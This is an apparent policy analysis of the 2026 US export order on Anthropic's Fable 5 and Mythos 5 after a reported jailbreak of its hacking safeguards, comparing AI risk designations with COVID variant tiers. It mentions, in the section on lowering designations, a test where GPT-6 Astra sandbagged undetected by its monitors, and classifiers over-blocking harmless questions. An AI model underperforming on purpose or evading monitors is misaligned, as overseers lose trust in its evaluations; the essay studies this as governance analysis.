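Anthropic published more evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after trying to reproduce Amazon's results with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so if these results are right, a Chinese model could already do what Amazon had got Fable to do.

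Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and only on the tasks in Amazon's report. Officials worried that the bypass might unlock the rest of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic says it did not, but matching the reported results with weaker models doesn't rule out that a persistent attacker could have got more from Fable.

### The government's reasons

Commerce published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out. The reasons have come out through leaked letters, remarks by officials and testimony to Congress.

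In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. He gave no basis for the need for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026).

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defence the next day. He said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted Fable back once Anthropic had fixed it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports that he rejected the claim that the bypass was minor,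 saying it is hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access. An administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* reports that another official described the order as specific to Anthropic's response and unlikely to extend to other companies. By that account, both the company's conduct and the model's abilities prompted the order.

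Officials were also worried about who already had Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic got approval for a list of 111 organisations and then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Tom's Hardware mentions a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass.

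These concerns call for different remedies. The bypass of Fable's safeguards is a reason to withdraw Fable until it is fixed, but hardly a reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners and was supposed to have fewer safeguards. Concern about foreign access to Mythos would explain why the order covered both models and based its restrictions on nationality, but a better filter on Fable would not address that concern. Most likely, the bypass prompted an order that some officials already wanted for other reasons.

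Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, denied that Jassy had prompted the order. He told a House committee in July that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said the work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this capable. But without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether that was the government's reasoning.

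### What changed before the order was lifted

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the model reaching the wrong users) and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

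Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the classifier. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that he lifted the controls because Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

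Neither step involved a less capable model. The lifting of the order fits both Anthropic's account of the bypass and Sacks's. If the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic says, the new classifier cannot have reduced the danger much, and the government's main gain was a say in future releases. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks said, the classifier mattered a great deal.

### An order without a published criterion

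The order was imposed and lifted without a published criterion for either decision. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and Commerce had often used them to block chip sales to China. Kessler said they do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that a licence application does.

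On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard and what would lead it to rescind the order. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), requested answers by 26 June. In July, Kessler described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). The order therefore came before the standards, whereas Anthropic's own thresholds, though vague, existed before the models it applied them to.

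The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual support for the concern about military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner in the world. Commerce had advised companies for years that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, is not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless".

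Two proposals for a standard for scoring jailbreaks appeared while the dispute was being settled. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others can get it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, has similar criteria but would put CAISI and the National Security Agency in charge. This is better because the companies would otherwise write the scale for grading their own failures.

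Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. It might score high for ease of use, because Anthropic itself called the bypass relatively simple. Neither proposal set the threshold that would have mattered in June, the score at which the government should take a model off the market.

### Costs for users

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. Most could go back to an older Claude model, so for many the loss was probably an inconvenience. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost it for at least two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

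Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The claim of existential harm is hard to believe, because Fable had been available for only three days before the shutdown. Legion's narrower argument, that it was losing ground in a fast-moving market, is more plausible.

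Some problems outlasted the order. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about this and about refusals of basic biology questions. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own models.

### Overreaction, justified pause or impossible to judge

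Many security specialists thought the government had overreacted. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking it to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Even some supporters of export controls on AI were puzzled. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told GDN Online that the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing their research.

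There is still a reasonable case for a pause. Anthropic had said that the hacking skills of Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so releasing Fable safely depended on its safeguards. When several companies warn of a flaw in those safeguards, officials cannot know within a day how extensive it is. Taking Fable offline for a few days while CAISI reproduced the finding would have been a sensible precaution, and Anthropic could have offered to do so.

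The order went well beyond that. It also covered Mythos 5, shut out allied governments' own testers and kept Fable offline for more than two weeks over results that, by Anthropic's account, a much weaker model could match. CAISI could have checked that claim quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, left the dispute over the facts open but condemned the government for acting without warning. He seems right to separate the reasons for the order from the way it was carried out. Whether officials had good reason to act depends partly on evidence they have kept secret, including the other companies' warnings and the suspected Chinese access, but it is already possible to judge that the order's breadth was a poor match for the stated risk.

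The order influenced other developers even though the government sent no further letters. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary procedure for showing models to the government before release. That may encourage companies to cooperate before a release but discourage them from being open afterwards. A developer that expects a reported bypass to lead to a shutdown has a reason to keep such reports quiet, much as the travel bans of 2021 gave governments a reason to report new variants late.

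## Variants and AI models compared: triggers, announcements and errors

The table compares the main designations. For variants, the day count starts when scientists first recognised the variant as distinct. For models marked with an asterisk, it starts with the developer's first public forecast that an upcoming model might reach the threshold, because developers seldom publish the date of their first worrying test result.

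| Case | Trigger | Evidence missing | Days to designation | Who decided | Wording | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Growth during a lockdown | Severity, immune escape | 10 | Public Health England | "Moderate confidence" | Right |
| Delta | Growth in India, laboratory hints | Severity, a clean comparison with other variants | 72 to 99 | WHO | "Some available information" | Right but late |
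| Omicron | Mutations, steep rise in cases, reinfections | Severity, antibody tests, vaccine protection | 7 | WHO | "Indicative of a detrimental change" | Right, though milder per case |
| Mu (middle tier) | Mutations, antibody evasion | Whether it could outgrow Delta | At least 30 | WHO | "Variant of interest" | Faded |
| Claude Opus 4 | Results too close to the line to clear it | What novices can do in a laboratory | About 90* | Anthropic | "Precautionary and provisional" | Undecided |
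| ChatGPT agent | Small gains on biology tests | Direct evidence of help to novices | 29* | OpenAI | No "definitive evidence" | Undecided |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Experts' estimates of uplift | Further study of that uplift | Not published | Google DeepMind | Needs more study | Company cleared it within four months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Passed all three hacking tests | Attacks on defended networks | 67 to 96* | OpenAI | "Cannot rule out" | Never confirmed |
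| Astra | Hacking tests, expert assessment | Attacks on hardened products | A few, then 25 to confirm | OpenAI | "Cannot rule out", later "meets" | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a bypass | How much the bypass unlocked | 1 | US Commerce Department | No published reasons | Lifted after 18 days, still disputed |

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. WHO lists the earliest known sample instead, and that date can be revised. In June 2021 WHO dated Lambda's to August 2020, but it now gives December 2020. Counting from the earliest sample, Beta's designation took as long as Delta's. Beta's first sample dates from May 2020, and WHO designated it seven months later, in December.

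None of the decision-makers in the table had proof of serious harm when they decided, so they acted on something quicker to measure, such as growth, mutations or a test score. Hospital data resolved most of the open questions about the variants of concern within weeks or months. Among the models, only Astra has firm confirmation, and it concerns hacking, where testers can attack a real product and see what happens. Two of the three biology designations are still undecided, and the third ended on the basis of the company's own statement.

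Evidence doesn't explain the differences in speed very well. WHO's evidence of growth was hardly better for Omicron than it had been for Delta in April 2021, yet WHO acted at least ten times faster. Preparation seems to matter more. By November 2021, South African laboratories knew what a missing S gene might mean, and WHO had recently dealt with Delta. OpenAI had chosen its three hacking tests, and announced twice that its models were getting close, before GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all.

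The table shows no delayed designations for AI models, but this is weaker evidence that developers act promptly than it looks, because the table can list only decisions that somebody made. A variant that WHO misses still turns up in hospitals, whereas a model that a developer wrongly leaves in a lower tier comes to light only if someone misuses it and investigators can trace the help back to the model.

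### A rule for acting before proof

None of these decisions rested on proof, so it makes more sense to judge them by whether the safeguards were worth the burden they imposed, given how likely the danger was, than by whether the danger was proven at the time.

Suppose the safeguards cost C whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, and would avert harm H if it is. Call the probability of danger p. Doing nothing then costs p × H on average, and safeguards cost C, so a designation is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or

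p > C ÷ H

Weather forecasters know this as the cost-loss model and use it for decisions such as when to grit a road.

H covers only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they stop half of all attacks, H is half as large and the cutoff doubles. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, H is close to zero and there is no case for the safeguards. Anthropic in effect made this argument when it showed that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon had got from Fable 5.

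The following numbers are invented. Safeguards cost 1 and avert a harm of 20, so the cutoff is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Before testing, experts think that 20% of models of this kind are dangerous. They have a quick test, which 95% of dangerous models fail, but so do 70% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| Result | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
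| Fails the test | 190 | 560 | 25% |
| Passes the test | 10 | 240 | 4% |

Failing raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 25%, because harmless models fail nearly as often as dangerous ones. Passing lowers it from 20% to 4%, because harmless models are six times as likely to pass (30% against 5%). A weak test of this kind can therefore help rule out danger but does little to establish it. Even failing three independent tests like this would raise the probability to only 38%. Real tests overlap a good deal, so three failures would be weaker evidence than that.

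OpenAI meant its hacking tests for GPT-5.3-Codex to work this way. It set scores in advance, which it called "canary thresholds", and the model would "fail" if it scored too high to be cleared.

In the example, the model's 20% risk was above the 5% cutoff before anyone tested it. That risk is therefore the reason for the designation, and the test merely failed to remove it. With no safeguards, the total loss from the 1,000 models would be 4,000, all of it from harm. Safeguards on every model would reduce the total to 1,000. Using the test to spare the 250 models that pass would reduce it only slightly further, to 950, made up of 750 for safeguards and 200 for harm from the ten dangerous models that passed.

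A better test might still fail 95% of dangerous models but only 2% of harmless ones. A failure would then raise the probability to 92%. Taking over a fully protected browser, as Astra did, is close to such a test, because a model without serious hacking ability could hardly do it by luck.

The rule also supports having more than one tier. If a stricter set of safeguards cost 10 and averted the same harm of 20, its cutoff would be 50%, and a model at 25% would not qualify. It can therefore be right to block a model from giving a narrow range of biology answers when it would not be right to halt its development. Of eight lineages that WHO classed as variants of interest in 2021, one became a variant of concern, which is about the closest either field has to a real base rate. At that rate, a response is justified if it costs less than an eighth of the harm it would avert.

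By this standard, withdrawing both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users required either a high probability of danger or a very large harm to avert. Pausing only Fable 5 for a few days would have had to meet a much lower threshold.

### Objections to the rule

One objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. The 20% in the example is made up, and a panel of experts might say 5% or 50%.

The rule can tolerate a fair amount of disagreement because it depends only on which side of the cutoff a model is on. With a cutoff of 5%, an expert who says 10% and one who says 50% both favour safeguards. Their disagreement matters more when a model passes the test. With these numbers, a pass brings the probability below 5% only if it started below 24%, and a failure leaves it above 5% unless it started below about 4%. The test can therefore change the decision only if the starting probability is between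 about 4% and 24%. Someone who starts at 50% should keep the safeguards even after a pass, which may be why a good test result rarely reassures people who were already very worried.

Uncertainty about the size of the harm is a bigger problem. Estimates of a catastrophe's harm can differ by a factor of a thousand, and anyone who claims a large enough harm can lower the cutoff until no test could clear a model. The rule does nothing to prevent this. Frameworks partly prevent it by requiring a specific account of how the harm would happen: who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks, and which part of that the model supplies. An estimate without such an account should carry little weight.

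A second objection is that the rule adds up costs and harms regardless of who bears them. Other countries imposed travel bans on southern Africa after it warned them about Omicron, although the warning benefited everyone. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* raises the same problem for mass testing of people without symptoms. When infection is rare, many positive results are false, and the healthy people who receive them have to isolate.

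AI safeguards distribute their burdens in a similar way. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on its models deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. This applies the cutoff rule to single requests. A programmer whose harmless question gets blocked bears the burden but gets no more protection than anyone else. This objection doesn't overturn the rule, but it shows that a designation can be worthwhile overall and still unfair. The remedy is to compensate the people who bear the burden, or at least to narrow the safeguards, as OpenAI did by giving approved defenders fuller access to Astra.

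The third objection is warning fatigue. In the worked example, 560 of the 750 models that fail the test are harmless, so about three in four designations would be false alarms. If people start ignoring designations after enough false alarms, each false alarm does harm that the rule doesn't count.

### Does crying wolf wear people out?

There is some evidence, mostly from natural disasters, that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a paper that questions whether behavioral fatigue is real, cites many reports from wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides that fewer people obey an evacuation order after several unnecessary evacuations. Part of the effect may be tiredness, since evacuating is exhausting even when the plan works. That part would not carry over to a label on a virus or a model, because reading about a label takes most people little effort.

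False alarms would reduce public trust in warnings about AI models as well as variants. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* warns that frequent false alarms lower a government's credibility, and recommends explaining to the public why a mistaken alert went out. The paper takes the claim about credibility from earlier research and did not measure the effect in Korea.

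Safe experience weakens warnings even when nobody has made a mistake. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes experiments in which a warning had less effect on people who had already taken the risk safely. Warnings that came first could work, but their effect may fade as people have more safe experiences. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and almost none of them has seen one help with a weapon. People are therefore more likely to take a designation seriously if it comes on the day of release than if it follows months of uneventful use.

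Volcanoes provide the most useful comparison, because people who issue eruption warnings risk both false alarms and missed eruptions. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* finds the public more forgiving of false alarms than of missed eruptions. In 1976 and 1977 the authorities evacuated people around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, and were later judged right to have done so, even though the expected eruption did not follow. The failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. Compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions and the predictions repeatedly turn out wrong. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk instead, as fire-danger ratings do. It also cites research in which openness about uncertainty kept forecasters credible even when their forecasts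 were imperfect.

None of these studies covers variant tiers or AI designations, which have a different audience. WHO's requests go mainly to laboratories and health ministries, and a developer's safeguards take effect whether or not the public pays attention. Fatigue is also possible among staff and officials, but the disaster studies provide little evidence about it.

The rule can account for the fatigue that false alarms cause. Suppose each false alarm does extra damage equal to the cost of the safeguards. The cutoff in the example then rises from 5% to about 9.5%, and a model at 25% still qualifies. The extra damage would have to be more than five times the cost of the safeguards before that model fell below the cutoff. Fatigue is therefore a reason to use expensive or intrusive responses sparingly, but a poor reason to withhold cheap ones.

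Permanent risk labels are probably a bigger worry than mistaken ones. In August 2026, OpenAI was treating even the model it gives to free users as High in both biology and hacking, so the label no longer shows which releases deserve attention.

### What waiting costs

The rule so far assumes that the decision has to be made now, but a better test may be coming. Variants and models differ most in whether it makes sense to wait for it.

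If the better test in the invented example, which only 2% of harmless cases fail, takes three weeks, a developer can keep its models unreleased in the meantime. It then puts safeguards on 206 of the 1,000 models and misses ten dangerous ones, for a total cost of 406, compared with 950 for the quick test. Waiting is worthwhile as long as delaying a model costs less than about half as much as putting safeguards on it.

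When a variant doubles every few days, making a crude decision immediately is better than waiting to make an accurate one, because the harm begins while the agency waits. If half of the avoidable harm has happened after three weeks, the total loss from waiting is 2,306: 206 for the response, 200 for the variants the test misses, and 1,900 for the damage that the other dangerous variants did in the meantime. Responding to all 1,000 variants at once would have led to a total loss of 1,000.

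This is a good argument for WHO's quick decision on Omicron, and a reason to expect more patience from developers. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, and used the time to test the model further and build protections. The argument is weaker in biology, where the better test is a laboratory trial that takes months.

A model can do harm even if nobody outside the company can use it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that developing and testing more capable models internally carries growing risks. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came out of a test. Waiting for more evidence does little harm only if the company secures the model first, so even an internal model needs some safeguards before there is strong evidence of risk.

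A company that runs a model on its own computers can still withdraw it after release. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within five hours of the government's order. But if a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and run it without filters, and the developer cannot recall it by designating it later. The model is then much like a virus that has spread beyond the country where it arose. The developer therefore has to make the whole decision before publication, and has to allow for the better tools users will later attach to the model.

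### Where the analogy breaks down

As a variant spreads, scientists eventually learn most of what people wanted to know about it. When British advisers met on 18 December 2020, they knew of four deaths in about 1,000 Alpha cases and could conclude nothing from them. A later English analysis of nearly 840,000 people found that those infected with Alpha were about 1.5 times as likely to be admitted to hospital as people with older viruses. By June 2021, six months after the first designations, WHO could publish a table of findings on how each variant of concern spread, how ill it made people, and how well tests and vaccines worked against it.

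The process has limits. In the same table, WHO still listed more severe disease as "not confirmed" for Beta, Gamma and Delta. A study in Singapore had estimated that Delta multiplied the odds of needing oxygen or intensive care, or of dying, by 4.9, but the interval ran from 1.4 to almost 31. Still, data kept coming in from infections that were happening anyway, so nobody had to infect people deliberately to collect it.

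A successful designation of an AI model prevents the evidence that would justify it from appearing. If the filters on Opus 4 work, nobody learns what a novice with bad intentions would have done without them. A developer can count the requests its classifiers block, but this shows only that someone asked, not that they could have built a weapon. The only substitute is deliberate testing on unfiltered models, which is slow, expensive and controlled by the developer. AI designations will therefore look unproven for longer than variant designations did, but that alone is not evidence that they were mistaken.

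AI models are also less fixed than variants. A variant has the same mutations everywhere, and putting it in a higher tier does not change the virus, so health agencies assess the same hazard that people encounter. A model's danger depends on its tools, its filters and who has access to it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are one underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI wrote that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access", so the rating describes what the model could do for a privileged user and is little guide to what an ordinary customer will get.

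### Who judges, and what they stand to gain

WHO describes its expert advisers on variants as independent, and they have no product to sell. They still face some pressure, because WHO depends on governments for genomes and case reports, and a designation can be expensive for the country that supplied the data.

A developer has a product to sell, which could distort even an honest calculation under the rule. In the example, safeguards cost 1 and avert a harm of 20, so the cutoff is 5%. Suppose the developer pays the whole cost but would itself suffer only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. For the developer, the averted harm is then 2 and the cutoff is 50%. It would release a model without safeguards despite a 25% chance that the model was dangerous, even if everyone involved had reasoned carefully.

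A high rating can also benefit the developer. After OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers. A high rating can work as advertising too, because customers who want a powerful model may well read it as praise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces Astra as the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first to reach Critical.

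These incentives push ratings in opposite directions, so outsiders can't correct for them by assuming that every developer rates its models too low. The bias probably depends on how much the rating would disrupt the developer's work. A precautionary rating earns goodwill with little disruption when the safeguards are cheap and ready, as they were for biology in 2025. If a rating would halt development for months, the incentives all favor a lower one, and no case in the table has yet tested a developer in that situation.

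Independent review would help with both. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to appoint outside reviewers for its Risk Reports who have no major conflicts of interest and can see almost the full text. But it said its models at the time did not yet require such a review, and it chooses the reviewers itself, so this still falls short of WHO's arrangement. Leaving the decision to a government is not enough either. The Commerce Department had no model to sell, but its independence was of limited use to outsiders because it published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

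### "Cannot rule out" and graded confidence

OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra. The phrase is honest and fits a framework built on a yes-or-no question, but it conveys little information. It is true of a model with a 6% chance of being dangerous, a model with a 90% chance, and a model that nobody has tested. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase whether OpenAI has alarming results or no results.

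In December 2020, British advisers separated what they believed about the Alpha variant from what they didn't know. On the 17th, the government's main scientific advisory group recorded only "indications" that Alpha might be spreading faster (*SAGE 73 minutes*, 2021). A day later, NERVTAG said it had moderate confidence that it was, listed the open questions separately, and said when it expected data on several of them. Better figures on reinfections, deaths and the ages of those infected would come the following week, and antibody tests would take at least a week longer.

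OpenAI could have made a similar announcement for Astra. For example, it could have stated high confidence that the model finds unknown flaws, low confidence that it can break into many hardened systems, and a date for the browser test. This would have disclosed nothing useful to an attacker.

Grades also have drawbacks, because they are expert judgements with no calculation behind them and people misread them. "Low confidence" that a variant is spreading rapidly, for example, does not mean that it is probably harmless. In a January 2021 note, NERVTAG (2021) had only "low confidence" that two variants from Brazil were growing rapidly. One of them was Gamma, which WHO had made a variant of concern ten days earlier, and by June WHO listed it as more transmissible.

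The grade and the action therefore need separate statements. One of OpenAI's researchers did this well when ChatGPT agent came out, saying that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). He treated the probability as uncertain but high enough to require safeguards. ECDC's tiers also separate the two. Its *SARS-CoV-2 variant classification criteria and recommended Member State actions* grades the strength of the evidence, grades the expected effect on cases from "unclear" through "possible" to "likely", and lists the recommended actions separately.

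Developers also need to keep their wording consistent after the announcement. OpenAI's "treated as High" became "hits 'high'" in its chief executive's post about GPT-5.3-Codex, much as the words "very high" obscured WHO's doubts about Omicron.

### The price of reporting early

Both fields depend on early reports from those who may suffer for making them. South Africa lost its flights within hours of reporting Omicron. AI developers face a newer pressure, the prospect of government review. After the order against Fable 5, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". If the government decides which models are at that level partly from what developers report, a developer that rates its own model highly makes that review more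 likely.

Such a penalty probably does more damage with AI than with viruses. A government that conceals a variant is likely to be found out, because travellers carry it to countries that sequence virus samples. But an alarming test result on an unreleased model can stay inside the company for as long as its staff keep quiet.

Anthropic responded to the order by opening a programme for outside researchers to submit bypasses of Fable's hacking safeguards, and promised to tell the government quickly about significant ones. It also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a report. Without one, a company takes a risk each time it passes on a report. A response fixed in advance, proportionate to the severity of the finding and the same for every model of similar ability, would remove most of that risk. For variants, the equivalent would be for governments to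 commit to helping a country that reports early, or at least to not singling it out once the variant is known to be elsewhere.

Developers don't clearly benefit from being the first to report a problem with their own models. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days after another company reported a flaw in it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after reporting its own suspicion about the model, though nobody outside the company knows how much of that time Astra would have needed anyway.

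## When an AI model's designation should be lowered

Developers have less reason to hesitate over a precautionary designation if they can withdraw it later. The published rules contain little detail on how to do so, and no developer appears to have formally moved a model down from ASL-3, High or Critical.

### What the rules allow

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it wrote that it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. The announcement did not set a date for that conclusion or specify what evidence would be enough. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic instead promises to "maintain or improve on" ASL-3 for models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons, and to keep its measures at least as robust over time. It could still decide that a particular model is below the threshold, because its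 regular Risk Reports must discuss which thresholds its models have crossed. But the policy does not describe how to withdraw an earlier conclusion.

The Preparedness Framework has no clause on withdrawing a designation. OpenAI assesses each new model, and each significant change to an old one, so a rating could fall from one version to the next without anyone formally lowering it.

Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold if the model that reached it is still far from the Critical Capability Level and its risks remain acceptable. This is riskier than clearing a single model, because the new threshold also applies to later models.

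Only the European Union has a procedure for a model's provider to ask an outside body to reconsider a designation. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", which brings legal duties to test the model and reduce its risks. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A complaint that the Commission misread the original evidence would not seem to qualify. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

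The procedure covers only models that the Commission designated by its own decision. Most large models instead enter the category because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs there. A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission of the model.

### No clear case so far

OpenAI's ratings have stayed level or risen. In the summer of 2026, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in both hacking and biology, and in August it did the same for updated versions of Sol and Luna. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in hacking and High in biology, and also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Further testing could have led to a quick reversal after the August suspicion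 about the first Astra model, but it confirmed the suspicion.

The closest thing to a downgrade came in November 2025, when Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. But the company had rewritten the weapons threshold since its first assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether it cleared the model because the model turned out to be less capable or because the threshold had changed.

The US Commerce Department lifted its order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of better safeguards and Anthropic's promises, not because the models had become less capable. A capability rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, so better safeguards are a good reason to release a model but not to lower its rating. OpenAI used to re-run its capability tests on models with safeguards in place, but dropped the practice in April 2025, calling it "flawed".

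A developer can also ease a model's safeguards without lowering its rating, which matters more to most users than a change in the rating itself. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to recalibrate them and widen access while the model stayed rated Critical.

### Four grounds that people confuse

Only some of the four common arguments for lowering a designation mean there is less danger. The table compares all four with ECDC's three criteria for de-escalating a variant.

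| Ground | Closest ECDC criterion | What happens to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence that the model is less capable | Evidence of no concerning properties | It was lower all along |
| Better defences in the world | Long circulation without effect, in part | It falls, whichever model an attacker uses |
| Equal capability available elsewhere | None | It stays the same or rises, while one developer's safeguards avert less of it |
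| A changed definition | None | Nothing |

#### Lower capability

The best reason to lower a model's designation is new evidence about the model, but a low test score is weak evidence. Tests tend to understate what a model can do, and a model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could underperform without the monitors detecting it. The testers set out to provoke this, so it doesn't show that any of Astra's real scores were false. But it does mean that a surprisingly low score needs a second kind of evidence, such as results from experts who tried hard to improve the model's performance. Where sandbagging is a concern, OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes it, or for a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability in place of the score.

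#### Better defences

Stronger defences reduce the danger from every model, including stolen ones and those whose weights anyone can download. For hacking, they could also lower a model's rating. OpenAI defines its Critical level partly by attacks on hardened systems, and a model that can break into many of these today may break into only a few once defenders fix the flaws it relies on.

In biology, defences such as screening orders for genetic material would make a model's help less useful, though they would not change what the model knows. But a model may help people get around the defence. SecureBio (2026) found in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. A developer that dropped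 its safeguards because screening had improved might therefore weaken the screening.

For rare catastrophes, a year without an attack is very weak evidence that defences are adequate. ECDC's criteria do allow a variant to be downgraded after it has circulated for a long time without effect, and Google DeepMind considers the history of related incidents when it judges a model's remaining risk. But suppose a model has a 25% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model without safeguards would lead to an attack in one year out of 20. A year without an attack then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 24%. If the safeguards were on all year, the lack of an attack is even weaker evidence about the model.

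#### Equal capability elsewhere

ECDC removed most variants from its list because a fitter variant had displaced them. A rival's new AI model does not displace an existing one in this way, because an attacker can use either. A model most closely resembles a variant that no longer circulates when its developer has retired it and its weights are still secure. A model with published weights may never stop circulating.

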